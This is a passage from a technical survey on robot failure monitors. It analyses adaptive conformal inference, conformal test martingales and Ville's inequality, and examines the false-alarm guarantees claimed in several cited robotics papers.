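The thresholds described so far stay fixed after calibration, and their guarantees no longer hold if the distribution of successful episodes changes. Ward and colleagues say that hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operators' behaviour are likely causes, and that long deployments need adaptive calibration or refitting. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) adjusts the threshold after every observation and doesn't require exchangeability, but it controls only the long-run share of errors. That share can differ greatly from the chance of a false alarm during an episode.

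### The update and its proof

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, designed ACI for forecasts whose outcomes become known one after another, such as the daily volatility of a stock. The forecaster gives a range of plausible values, and err_t is 1 if the true value falls outside it and 0 otherwise. For a monitor that applies the rule at every timestep, err_t is 1 if the score exceeds the threshold. The threshold is the (1 − α_t)-quantile of earlier scores, and the level α_t changes after each observation:

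α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

In this section, γ is a step size, not a threshold. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.005, an error lowers α_t by 0.00475, which raises the threshold. A step without an error raises α_t by 0.00025, so 19 error-free steps offset one error.

The proof starts by bounding α_t. If α_t is below 0, the threshold is infinite, so no error can occur and α_t rises. If α_t is above 1, the threshold is minus infinity, so every score exceeds it and α_t falls. Each update changes α_t by at most γ, so α_t always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.

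Now add up T updates. The intermediate levels cancel, which mathematicians call telescoping, and leave

α_{T+1} − α_1 = γ(αT − (err_1 + … + err_T)).

Dividing by γT gives

average error − α = (α_1 − α_{T+1})/(γT),

and the limits on α_{T+1} then give the bound of Gibbs and Candès:

|average error − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ)/(γT).

The bound requires no assumption about where the scores come from, so it holds even if an adversary chooses them. But the bound applies only to an average over the stream, so *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as weaker than the usual conformal guarantee.

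### How long is the long run?

Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 in their experiments. With α_1 = α = 0.05, the bound is then 191/T. For an episode of 200 steps, the share of steps with an alarm can differ from 5% by up to 95.5 percentage points, so any share from 0% to 100% satisfies the bound. The bound guarantees a difference of at most 5 points only after 3,820 steps, or about 19 such episodes.

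The bound is much tighter for too many alarms than for too few. The alarm rate can exceed 5% by at most (α_1 + γ)/(γT), or 11/T, so a 200-step episode has at most 21 steps with an alarm, about twice the intended ten. ACI is slow to correct too few alarms, because α_t rises by only 0.00025 per step without an alarm. If the threshold starts far too high, it can take thousands of steps to come down.

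A larger γ shortens the wait but makes the threshold less stable. With γ = 0.05, the average alarm rate is within 5 percentage points of the target after 400 steps, but one alarm moves α_t from 0.05 to 0.0025, and a second immediately after it makes the threshold infinite. Gibbs and Candès chose 0.005 because it kept α_t fairly stable while still letting it follow changes in their data. They also argue that the bound just after a bad start can't be much improved without assumptions about how good the starting level is.

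A monitor that raised an alarm at every twentieth step, regardless of the scores, would also meet the long-run target. Whether ACI's alarms are informative therefore depends on the scores. In the volatility forecasts, with a 10% error target, ACI's error rate over two-year windows stayed within the variation expected from independent errors at that rate. A fixed level failed badly for some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Gibbs and Candès examined 12 stocks and plotted four where the fixed level clearly failed. They report that ACI did well on all 12.

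### Five percent of steps or five percent of episodes

Alarms at 5% of timesteps can mean false alarms in 5% of successful episodes or in all of them, as the earlier example with 20 episodes showed, and ACI's update rule allows both patterns.

With 200 steps per episode, α_t can rise by 0.95 over 19 episodes without alarms, then fall by 0.95 during one episode where every step raises an alarm. Alternatively, each alarm can follow 19 steps without one, so that every episode has ten alarms and α_t keeps returning to the same value. The first pattern is extreme because scores would have to keep falling relative to earlier ones for 19 episodes. A monitor with steady, weakly correlated scores would produce something close to the second.

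A step-level target of 5% is unworkable if an alarm ends the episode. Each uninterrupted episode adds 200 steps without an alarm, so ACI needs at least ten alarms in other episodes to keep the long-run alarm rate at 5%. Each interrupted episode supplies only one. In the long run, the monitor therefore interrupts at least ten of every eleven episodes, or 91%, even if the policy never fails.

A much lower target limits the episode-level alarm rate. With α = 0.05/200, or 0.025% of steps, the union bound implies that at most 5% of episodes have an alarm in the long run. But if γ is still 0.005, a single alarm lowers α_t from 0.00025 to about −0.0047, and each quiet step then adds only 0.00000125. The threshold is infinite while α_t is negative, which lasts about 3,800 steps, so the monitor misses every failure in the next 19 episodes.

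### The monitor doesn't know which alarms were false

A volatility forecaster soon learns the true volatility. A failure monitor sees that a score crossed the threshold, but the alarm was false only if the episode would have succeeded. If the user counts every crossing as an error, ACI responds to a real failure by raising the threshold. This table shows what happens with γ = 0.005 when the nut slips and the score stays high:

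| Crossings in a row | α_t | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 95th percentile of earlier scores |
| 5 | 0.026 | 97.4th percentile |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 99.75th percentile |
| 11 | below 0 | infinite |

After 11 crossings the alarm stops, although the nut is still on the table. This does little harm if someone responded to the first alarm. But the raised threshold carries over into the next episode, which is a larger problem. If a worn gripper makes the nut slip in many episodes, ACI keeps raising the threshold until only 5% of steps cross it, whether or not those steps belong to failures.

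### One update per successful episode

The user can instead update the level α_i once per episode, after someone has confirmed that the episode succeeded. Let err_i be 1 if the highest score in successful episode i exceeded the threshold, and 0 otherwise. The threshold is the (1 − α_i)-quantile of the highest scores from earlier successful episodes, and it stays constant during an episode. Failed episodes don't change α_i. The same telescoping proof applies, but the average is now the share of successful episodes with a false alarm.

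With α_1 = 0.05 and γ = 0.05, the bound after N successes is 20/N, so about 400 labelled successes guarantee an average within 5 percentage points of the target. The limit on excess false alarms is again tighter. However the scores drift, the total number of false alarms never exceeds 5% of the number of successes by more than two, so 100 successes produce at most seven.

The monitor achieves this by raising no alarms for a while. Two false alarms in a row lower α_i from 0.05 to −0.045, which makes the threshold infinite until 18 more successes bring α_i back to 0. Any failure during that period goes undetected.

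The labels also have to include episodes with alarms. If every alarm stops the robot, every observed success is an episode without an alarm. The recorded err_i is then always 0, so α_i only rises and the threshold keeps falling, which causes more and more false alarms. To avoid this, the user can run the monitor silently for a time, or let the robot continue under supervision after some alarms.

Labels may also arrive late, for example when an engineer reviews videos in batches. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) analyses a version of ACI in which each update starts from the level used for the prediction whose outcome has just arrived. With a delay of 20 episodes, this splits the stream into 20 interleaved sequences, each with its own level, and multiplies the bound by about 20, so the user would need about 8,000 successes instead of 400. *Online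 Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) proposes the same interleaving for a method that decides when to request labels.

Keeping a single level and updating it whenever a label arrives seems better for this purpose. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) does this, and only the parts of its guarantee that depend on the step size grow with the maximum delay. By the telescoping argument, 400 successes would still be enough with a delay of 20, but the possible excess rises from two false alarms to 20, because every episode in a batch can have a false alarm before the first label arrives.

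El Halabi and Brandt also warn that a good overall average can hide a period with many errors, so in their simulations they report the largest deviation from the target over any 100 or 250 consecutive predictions. A robot operator could compute the same figure over consecutive successful episodes to find such periods.

### Learning from an expert who sometimes steps in

In interactive imitation learning, a human expert sometimes takes over from the robot, and the robot's policy later trains on the expert's actions. Those actions provide the true answers that ACI needs, but only at some timesteps. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2025) build an interval around the robot's planned action and count an error when the expert's action falls outside it. When the interval becomes too wide, the robot asks for help.

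Their method moves the interval's limit q directly, an approach called quantile tracking, instead of moving a level α_t. If p_t is the probability of seeing the expert's action at timestep t, the update is

q_{t+1} = q_t + (γ/p_t)(err_t − α)

when the expert acts, and q stays the same otherwise. Dividing by p_t compensates for the missing labels, so a label that had a 20% chance of arriving counts five times. The same weighting could help with alarms that stop the robot. The operator would let the robot continue after a random fifth of the alarms and count each false alarm found that way five times.

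If scores lie between 0 and B, and the step size γ and feedback probability p are constant, the bound on the deviation from α becomes B/(γT) + 1/(pT). With p = 0.2, the second term is 5/T instead of 1/T, so rare feedback loosens the bound most in short runs.

Zhao and colleagues state this bound for every run, but their proof averages over which labels arrive. The proof is in the appendix of *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024), an earlier version of the paper. Suppose B = 1, γ = 0.1, p = 0.1 and α = 0.1. The bound for 50 steps is then 40 points. In about 0.5% of runs, however, no label arrives in those 50 steps, so q never moves. If the interval starts too narrow, it can miss at every step, a deviation of 90 points. The bound should therefore apply to the expected error rate and not to each run.

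The paper acknowledges that robot deployments are finite while the guarantee is asymptotic. Its algorithm also resets q at the start of each deployment episode. This restarts the telescoping sum, so the bound doesn't tighten as episodes accumulate.

In simulation, the robot had to move a cup to the expert's preferred location, with up to 100 timesteps per attempt. At each timestep, the expert had a 20% chance of offering an action unprompted. The expert's preferred location changed at the fifth of 15 deployment episodes. Zhao and colleagues compared their method, ConformalDAgger, with EnsembleDAgger, which asks for help when several copies of the policy disagree or a classifier labels the situation unsafe.

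| | ConformalDAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Timesteps with expert action, fifth episode | about 60% | about 30% |
| Highest error rate, at the switch | 40% | 100% |
| Error rate later on | 20% | 40% |

ConformalDAgger reacted faster, but its later error rate was still twice the paper's 10% target for its hardware test. The guarantee also doesn't limit unnecessary requests for help. In the appendix, lowering the width at which the robot asks for help from 0.06 to 0.03 made it ask 70% to 80% of the time in the first episode, before the expert had changed anything.

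In the hardware test, a robot arm wiped a marker line off a whiteboard with a sponge. It had learned from 50 demonstrations with straight strokes, and the expert then changed to a zigzag. Over 25 attempts, ConformalDAgger requested about 35 timesteps of help in total, many more than when the expert kept to straight strokes. EnsembleDAgger's requests increased only slightly. After retraining, the ConformalDAgger policy made a more distinct zigzag, though this comparison was qualitative.

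### Avoiding a flying frisbee

Motion planning suits ACI better, because the robot can usually see where a moving obstacle went. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) simulated a drone that avoids a frisbee. Twenty times a second, the planner predicts the frisbee's next ten positions from its recent path and keeps a safety margin around each. ACI adjusts the margins as the true positions arrive. The planner can check a prediction ten steps ahead only after those ten steps have passed, so each update uses the error of an earlier prediction.

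Dixit and colleagues aimed to keep the drone safe with probability at least 1 − δ at each moment, where δ plays the role of α. Their theorem guarantees this only on average over time. It uses only the margins for predictions one step ahead and assumes that the planner always finds a path that respects them. A three-second flight has 60 updates. With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.05, the frisbee could leave its predicted region in up to 8.3% of them, or five steps, without violating the bound. Most such errors won't cause a collision, but a single one could.

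They ran 1,000 simulations for each value of δ and compared ACI with two other ways of setting the margins.

| δ | Margins from | Runs with a feasible plan | Frisbee avoided in those runs | Average closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | ACI | 83.8% | 99.2% | 2.91 |
| 0.025 | bootstrap | 87.4% | 100% | 14.2 |
| 0.025 | Kalman filter | 97.1% | 100% | 5.27 |
| 0.05 | ACI | 80.9% | 100% | 2.74 |
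| 0.05 | bootstrap | 90.3% | 100% | 4.97 |
| 0.05 | Kalman filter | 97.6% | 100% | 4.25 |

Dixit and colleagues emphasise that ACI let the drone pass closer to the frisbee and still avoid it, but the success rates exclude runs where the planner found no feasible path. At δ = 0.025, the planner found a feasible path and the drone avoided the frisbee in 83% of all runs with ACI, compared with 97% with the Kalman filter. Dixit and colleagues attribute the infeasible runs to sudden changes in the size of the margins when γ is too large.

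The implementation also departs from the theorem by keeping the adjusted level between 0 and 1 and capping the margin at the largest physically possible error. The cap is harmless if that limit is correct. But when an error would push the level below 0, holding it at 0 discards part of the correction, so the updates no longer telescope and the bound doesn't strictly apply.

### Variants that change the guarantee

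With a constant step size, the threshold keeps moving even when nothing about the robot changes. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that, for quantile tracking with independent data from one distribution, the threshold falls infinitely often so low that every new score exceeds it, and rises infinitely often so high that none does. A monitor updated once per success would therefore flag every successful episode at some times and none at others, even though its long-run false alarm rate was correct.

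The step size can shrink over time, for example in proportion to t^(−0.6). If the successes are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the threshold then converges to the true (1 − α)-quantile, and the false-alarm probability of each new episode approaches α. This is close to what a max-score threshold guarantees, but it holds only in the limit.

With a decaying step size, the long-run average still converges to α for arbitrary data, but the bound on its distance from α shrinks more slowly than with a constant step. For scores between 0 and 1 and a step size of t^(−0.6), the bound takes about 10,000 successes to fall to 5 percentage points, compared with 420 at a constant step of 0.05. By the thousandth success the step is only 0.016, so the threshold adapts slowly to a late change. The user can return to a larger step after a suspected change, and the average still converges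 if this happens rarely enough.

*Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (2023) borrows from control engineering to add two terms to quantile tracking. One responds to the total excess of errors so far, and the other forecasts the next scores. *Relevance-Aware Thresholding in Online Conformal Prediction for Time Series* (2025) explains that, by default, the first term becomes infinite once the excess is too large. *Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics with Conformal Prediction* (2025), which uses the method without the forecasting term, again describes the guarantee as long-run coverage. Forecasting could help a monitor predict the high scores that normally come with placing the nut, but it could equally predict the rising scores of a failure and raise the threshold above them.

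Some methods add guarantees about the quality of the threshold. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) presents a method that keeps long-run coverage when some labels are missing and also achieves sublinear regret. This means the average gap in loss between its thresholds and the best fixed threshold in hindsight shrinks towards zero. A rule that raised alarms on a timetable would not generally achieve this.

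None of these variants limits the chance of an alarm during a particular episode. In *Conformalized Adaptive Forecasting of Heterogeneous Trajectories*, Zhou, Lindemann and Sesia (2024) obtain a guarantee for whole trajectories by reintroducing the assumption of exchangeability. They run ACI along each calibration trajectory, record the farthest it goes outside its ACI band, and widen the band for a new trajectory by the conformal quantile of those distances.

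A failure monitor could use the same construction with the score's largest excess over the moving threshold, as long as ACI starts from the same point in every episode. The false-alarm rate over whole episodes is then at most α for any γ the user fixes beforehand, even though the threshold updates on crossings. The threshold would adapt to a noisy but successful episode. It would also rise during a real failure, so the user would need to check on recorded failures whether the adaptation is worth having.

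### When a long-run average is the right target

An average over steps makes sense when each step has its own outcome and consequences, as with the frisbee's position. It is rarely the right target for alarms, because one alarm is enough to interrupt an episode.

An average over successful episodes suits an operator who mainly cares about total interruptions. Suppose one person supervises a fleet of warehouse robots that complete 1,000 labelled picks a day, and has time for about 50 false alarms a day. This person cares little about which picks are interrupted, and the fleet completes 400 successful picks in less than half a day. ACI can keep false alarms near 50 a day as grippers wear out and products change, as long as episodes with alarms are labelled too.

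Adaptive conformal inference is a poor fit for a surgical robot with 19 recorded successes. Each interruption is highly disruptive, and the average false alarm rate might not settle within the robot's useful life. Periods with an infinite threshold, when no alarm can be raised, are also a problem wherever a missed failure is dangerous. The user can cap the threshold so that very high scores always raise an alarm, but the long-run limit on false alarms then fails if successful episodes' scores drift above the cap.

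## Can an alarm rule stay valid without a fixed end time?

Calibrating a threshold on whole episodes requires successful episodes that have ended, because the calibration uses each episode's highest score. Some robots work without a natural end, such as one that patrols a warehouse until someone calls it back. A conformal test martingale limits false alarms no matter how long the monitor runs, but it requires exchangeable scores, and the scores within one robot episode aren't exchangeable even when nothing is wrong. Several groups have tried to overcome this problem, but few of their detectors have a proof that covers a whole episode.

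### Betting against exchangeability

The method treats monitoring as a series of bets against the claim that the scores are exchangeable. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) traces it to a 2003 paper by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues. For each new score s_n, the monitor computes an online conformal p-value, which is roughly the share of scores so far that are at least as high:

p_n = (number higher than s_n + θ_n × number equal to s_n)/n.

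The second count includes s_n itself, and θ_n is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. If the 20th score is the highest so far, its p-value is θ_20/20, which lies between 0 and 0.05.

If the scores are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, as *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) explains. They are uniform by the rank argument, and independent because a new score's rank doesn't depend on the order in which the earlier scores arrived.

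The user also chooses a betting function f, which is never negative and averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. The monitor starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and multiplies it by f(p_n) after each score:

M_n = f(p_1) × f(p_2) × … × f(p_n).

Under exchangeability, each factor has an expected value of 1 regardless of the earlier p-values, so the expected capital after the next bet equals the current capital. A process with this property is called a martingale.

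Failures should produce unusually high scores and therefore small p-values. *Testing randomness* (2019) uses betting functions that pay out on small p-values, such as f(p) = 0.5·p^(−0.5):

| p-value | Capital multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 2.24 |
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.5 |

Two p-values of 0.01 turn the starting capital into 25. Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how often this happens by chance:

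P(M_n ≥ 1/α for some n) ≤ α.

With α = 0.05, the limit is 20. To see why the inequality holds, suppose many monitors each stop betting once their capital reaches 20. Their average capital can't rise above 1. No monitor's capital is negative, so if more than 5% of them reached 20, the average would exceed 0.05 × 20 = 1. This argument holds for any number of scores, so the monitor needs no fixed end time.

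*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) calls the inequality "quite tight" in practice, but how tight it is depends on the bet. With the bet above, the capital averages 40 when it first passes 20, so the chance of ever passing 20 is 1/40, or 2.5%. A limit of 10 would be enough to keep the chance at 5%. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) shows that the user can find a lower limit for other bets by simulating the capital exactly, with uniform random numbers in place of the p-values.

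The capital also shrinks while scores are ordinary, typically by about 18% per score. Its average stays at 1 only because it grows large by chance in a few runs. After 19 ordinary scores the typical capital is about 0.026, and reaching 20 then takes five p-values of 0.01 instead of two. After 100 ordinary scores it takes 14. The Python package described in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) offers a version that spreads the bets over many possible starting times, which makes late changes easier to detect and keeps the false-alarm limit.

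*Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (2024) warns that the capital may not be a fair measure of evidence if someone uses the raw scores to decide when to stop, because it is a martingale only relative to the history of p-values. This doesn't affect the alarm rule, because the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/α is the same whatever else the operator sees.

### What goes wrong inside an episode

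A running total such as STAC's is the clearest case because it rises throughout every episode, so each new total is the highest so far even when the robot places the nut perfectly. If θ_n is 0.5 each time, the capital passes 20 at the ninth timestep and the monitor interrupts a normal, successful episode. Scores that don't accumulate cause a milder version of this problem whenever the task moves from a quiet phase to a noisy one. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) describes exchangeability as generally inappropriate for systems whose successive observations depend on each other.

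Comparing each score only with calibration scores from the same timestep removes the effect of the phases and makes each p-value valid on its own. Multiplying them also requires each factor to average at most 1 given the earlier ones. This condition can fail because an episode with slightly high scores tends to keep having them. In the extreme case, an episode has the same p-value at every timestep, and any value below 0.25 makes the capital grow without end. With the limit at 20, the monitor would then interrupt 18.5% of successful episodes that last 20 timesteps and 23.5% of those that last 100.

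Reusing one calibration set adds another kind of dependence, which *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) analyses. If the calibration scores happen to be low, all the later p-values are too small. If each is half its correct size, each factor is 1.41 times too large, and after 20 timesteps the capital is 1,024 times too large. The paper proposes more conservative p-values that are valid, with high probability, for the calibration set at hand. These account for the shared calibration set but not for the dependence between consecutive timesteps.

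Online p-values avoid the shared set by adding every new score to the reference pool. High scores from a failure then join the pool and make later high scores look ordinary. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes this effect, known as test-time contamination. Suppose an episode has 19 ordinary, exchangeable scores before the nut slips, and every later score is higher than all 19. The typical capital then takes 11 more timesteps to pass 20, compared with six if the 19 ordinary scores remained the only reference.

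The proposed remedies each replace exchangeable timesteps with another assumption:

| Source of the bets | What must be true | What Ville's inequality then limits |
|---|---|---|
| One number per finished episode | episodes are exchangeable | false reports of a change across episodes |
| A p-value at each timestep | each p-value is valid given the earlier ones | false alarms during an episode |
| Repeated samples from a generative model | the p-values of samples from one image are independent | false alarms at a single timestep |
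| A model of normal dynamics | the model is right about the average next step | false alarms during an episode |

### Whole episodes as the unit

If each finished episode supplies one number, such as its highest score, the exchangeability assumption is as plausible as it was for the max-score threshold. But the capital then changes only after each episode ends, so it can show that the stream of episodes has changed but can't be used to stop a robot during a failing episode.

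*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tests for changes across episodes by training a network to judge whether two inputs come from the same distribution. If nothing has changed, the network can only guess. Each correct answer multiplies the test's capital by 1.46 and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.54, so the average factor under guessing is 1. Raising an alarm when the capital reaches 100 therefore limits each monitor's chance of a false alarm to 1% over the whole deployment.

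They tested this on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway, with one monitor for the camera images and another for the system's outputs. Image noise should trigger only the image monitor, whereas a new airport also changes the outputs. Their method took an average of 14.9 iterations to detect the noise and 21.7 to detect the new airport, compared with 38.1 and 62.8 for a conformal martingale. It takes at least 13 correct answers for the capital to reach 100, so 14.9 is close to the fastest possible. Neither method raised a false alarm in 100 trials of at most 200 samples each. This is consistent with the 1% limit, but 100 trials are too few to test it closely.

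*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) also uses Ville's inequality, but to compare two robot policies. Each comparison between the policies' results contributes one factor to a running product, and the inequality limits the chance of a wrong verdict however many trials the researchers run. The method doesn't address alarms during a trial.

### A detector for cars

In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) needed alarms within an episode. Cyber-physical systems are machines that software controls through sensors and motors. In their main test, a simulated car approached a stopped car at 90 to 100 km/h, and a network trained only on light rain estimated the distance from camera images. Heavier rain could make the network misjudge the distance, which could cause a crash.

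Their first detector uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then generates similar ones. At each frame it generates N images, measures how far each is from the camera image, and compares these errors with those of 2,040 calibration images. This gives N p-values, which the detector multiplies into a capital for that frame alone. (It averages over power bets of different strengths instead of using one.)

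Cai and Koutsoukos argue that the N generated images are exchangeable and that their p-values are therefore independent. The images may be exchangeable with each other, but they all come from the same camera frame, and each p-value compares one of them with calibration images. If the frame is unusual, all N errors are large and all N p-values are small. Suppose ten p-values are all 0.05, which could happen for one normal frame in 20. The bet 0.5·p^(−0.5) would then turn a capital of 1 into 3,125 in a single frame. If the p-values were independent, Ville's inequality would limit the probability of this to 1 in 3,125. In the paper's own example, the network reconstructed a speed-limit sign badly, which made the capital rise during a normal approach.

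The second detector uses a network trained to map normal images near a fixed point, and scores each frame by its squared distance from that point. It computes a p-value for each frame and multiplies the last N p-values. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that successive frames are correlated and that a running product would keep growing even on normal inputs. They assume that frames within a short window are exchangeable because they differ mainly by random noise. But frames that barely differ also have nearly the same p-value, so a short window makes the dependence stronger.

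Neither detector uses a limit from Ville's inequality. The first applies CUSUM, a running sum that rises when values are higher than normal, to the logarithm of its capital. Cai and Koutsoukos searched for limits that kept the average delay below 25 frames, apparently using the same 200 episodes on which they report results. The rain stayed light in 108 of these episodes and became heavier than in training in the other 92, and both detectors caught all 92.

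| Detector | Images or frames (N) | False alarms in 108 episodes | Average delay in frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 5 | 2 | 17.9 |
| Generated images | 10 | 0 | 18.7 |
| Recent frames | 10 | 1 | 14.4 |
| Recent frames, lower limit | 20 | 1 | 12.0 |
| Recent frames, higher limit | 20 | 0 | 13.3 |

At 20 frames per second, all these delays are under a second. The false-alarm counts are low, but the limits are very high. In the fourth row the limit is 16. If it applies to the logarithm of the capital, as the paper's plots suggest, the capital must reach almost nine million to trigger an alarm. With valid bets and about 140 frames per episode, fewer than 0.002% of episodes would have a false alarm. One false alarm in 108 episodes is therefore strong evidence that the p-values were dependent.

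Cai and Koutsoukos also tested whether the method detects painted lines on the road that mislead a self-driving car. It raised an alarm in all 105 episodes, but the car crashed in only 69. The other 36 alarms correctly flagged unfamiliar images, but would count as false alarms for someone who only wanted crash warnings.

*The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) also uses an empirical reference to monitor generalist policies. It pools scores from 50 successful episodes to estimate the normal mean and spread for CUSUM. Pooling timesteps this way doesn't give a limit on false alarms over a whole episode.

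### CODiT's guarantee covers one window

*CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) is designed to detect problems that no single image reveals, such as a car skidding or a camera that keeps sending the same frame. It speeds up, reverses or shuffles a window of 16 frames, or leaves it unchanged, and a network predicts which of these it did. The network was trained on normal driving and tends to make larger errors on unfamiliar windows.

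CODiT repeats this n times with randomly chosen changes, turns each error into a p-value, and combines the p-values using Fisher's method, a standard formula for independent p-values. It flags the window if the combined value is below ε. Kaur and colleagues take only one random window from each calibration drive so that the calibration windows are independent, and they state a theorem that the chance of falsely flagging a window is at most ε.

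The theorem applies to one window, not a whole drive. A drive of 140 frames contains 125 overlapping windows, so a 5% limit for the whole drive would require ε = 0.04% for each window by the union bound. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that even the average rate over a sequence is guaranteed only with a fresh calibration set for every window. They reuse one fixed set because computing fresh ones would be too slow.

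The proof for a single window also has a gap. It assumes the n p-values are independent because the detector chooses the changes and calibration windows independently, but all n come from the same test window. If that window is hard to interpret whatever the change, all the p-values are small. In the extreme case where they are equal, a nominal 5% limit would flag 16% of normal windows with n = 5 and 25% with n = 20.

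This error didn't show up in their measurements. With 14 calibration windows from drives without skids and n = 5, the false-detection rate stayed well below ε at every level tested. With about 862 windows, it matched ε on average. But to get that many, they used every overlapping window from 34 drives, which breaks the theorem's rule of one window per drive.

CODiT detected changes quickly. Kaur and colleagues compared it with the autoencoder detector of Cai and Koutsoukos, with both set to flag 5% of normal windows. In fog, CODiT flagged the first unfamiliar window, while the older detector took 33 windows on average. At night, CODiT took 1.4 windows and the older detector took 73. CODiT's score separated normal from unfamiliar driving much better in these tests, but the results don't show how many normal drives it would interrupt.

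### Betting on a model of normal dynamics

Ville's inequality doesn't require exchangeability. The factors can come from any quantity whose average next value, given everything so far, is known. The capital may also shrink on average, which makes it a supermartingale. An e-process is a more general measure of evidence with the same limit.

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) bet against a barrier certificate in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*. A barrier certificate is a function B of the robot's state that is never negative, is at least 1 outside a safe region, and doesn't rise on average from one timestep to the next. If all three conditions hold, the probability that the robot ever leaves the safe region is at most B's starting value. Engineers often learn B from data, so the third condition can fail on the real system.

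At each timestep, the monitor multiplies its capital by

1 + λ_t(B_{t+1} − B_t),

where the user's rule chooses the stake λ_t from earlier changes in B. If B rises from 0.20 to 0.25 and the stake is 4, the factor is 1.2. The stake can't exceed 1/B_t, which keeps the factor from becoming negative. While the certificate is valid, the factor averages at most 1 given the whole past, so phases and correlations don't matter. An alarm at 1/α then has an episode-level false-alarm rate of at most α, without a calibration set or a fixed end time.

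Cao and colleagues checked this with α = 0.05 on a simulated system with a valid certificate. They ran 1,000 simulations of 400 timesteps from each of 1,000 starting states. Even for the worst starting state, the monitor raised an alarm in 0.9% of runs.

However, an alarm counts as false here only if the certificate is valid. In another simulation, an added disturbance made the certificate invalid, and the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs although none left the safe region. These alarms don't violate the theorem, but an operator who counts interrupted safe runs would see a false-alarm rate of 47%. Even with a valid certificate, the rate among successful episodes can exceed the overall 5% limit, though by less. If 90% of episodes succeed and all the false alarms occur in them, the rate could be as high as 5%/0.9, or 5.6%.

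The certificate also limits how much evidence a single episode can provide. Suppose B starts at 0.1 and rises steadily to 1 as the robot reaches the edge of the safe region. Because the stake is capped, the capital can grow at most tenfold and never reaches 20. This is reasonable, since the certificate allows the robot to leave the safe region in up to 10% of episodes, but it means such a monitor can miss a robot heading straight for danger.

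In tests with a generalist policy, Cao and colleagues added faults such as rotated movement commands or a constant push on the robot's hand. The monitor stopped the arm when it raised an alarm.

| | No stop | Stop at alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty episodes that left the workspace | 83 of 180 | 19 of 180 |
| Faulty episodes that completed the task | 12 of 180 | 10 of 180 |

No fault-free episode raised an alarm. In some of the missed failures, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 timesteps, before enough evidence had built up.

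This test used α = 0.10 but a limit that starts below 10 and rises over 300 timesteps, which catches failures sooner. With that limit, the paper's theorem bounds the false alarm rate at 27%, not 10%. A constant limit of 10 keeps the 10% guarantee, but 40 faulty episodes left the workspace, compared with 19 under the rising limit. The paper also proves that no limit fixed in advance can drop below 1/α at any timestep and still keep the false alarm rate at or below α for every possible evidence process.

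Other recent sequential tests depend on different models. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* tests whether observed transitions agree with a model's predictions. In *Anytime-Valid Sequential Verification for Sensing-Efficient Robot Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (2026), a robot scans a map repeatedly, and each cell is tested with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the scans are under two hypotheses. Dividing the error budget among the cells limits the error probability for the whole episode, but only if the simulator's model of the sensor is correct.

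*E-valuator* (2025) monitors AI agents and aims to ensure that at most a fraction α of correct runs ever trigger an alarm, which is the guarantee a failure monitor needs. It tests whether the scores so far, including how they depend on each other, fit successful or failed runs. The likelihood ratio of the two score distributions would be a martingale during successful runs if the user knew both distributions exactly, but only approximately a martingale if the user estimated them from a few dozen robot episodes.

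### Calibrating the capital on whole episodes

A user who doubts these assumptions can treat the capital as an ordinary failure score and set a max-score threshold on it, which is valid however the timesteps depend on each other. With 19 successful episodes and α = 0.05, the threshold is the highest capital that any of them reached, however large. Cai and Koutsoukos could have set their detectors' thresholds this way, with a guarantee, instead of searching for them.

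The calibrated limit is valid only for new episodes like those in the calibration set, including their length. An engineer could monitor an endless patrol in one-hour segments, but would have to divide the 5% error allowance among all future hours. For a series of episodes, Cao and colleagues suggest halving the share each time. Applied to the patrol, this would give the first hour 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and so on. A finite conformal threshold would then need 39 successful calibration segments for the first hour, 639 for the fifth and 20,479 for the tenth. With a valid model of the robot's dynamics, the limit stays at 20 for the whole patrol and needs no calibration segments.

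## How is a lasting change detected across many episodes?

A camera can slip in its mount, a gripper can wear down, or a factory can switch to a different nut. New successful episodes may then no longer resemble the calibration episodes, in which case the threshold loses its guarantee. To detect this, the user can run a second monitor that takes one number from each successful episode, such as its highest score, and tests whether the new numbers are still exchangeable with the old ones. We call its signal a drift alarm to distinguish it from the alarm that stops the robot during an episode.

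A lasting change can be detected from the scores only if it affects them. In a simulated task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block, Ward and colleagues recoloured the block, halved its friction or removed it entirely. Their world model's uncertainty was generally higher in each case than in normal episodes.

### Why a long normal period delays the alarm

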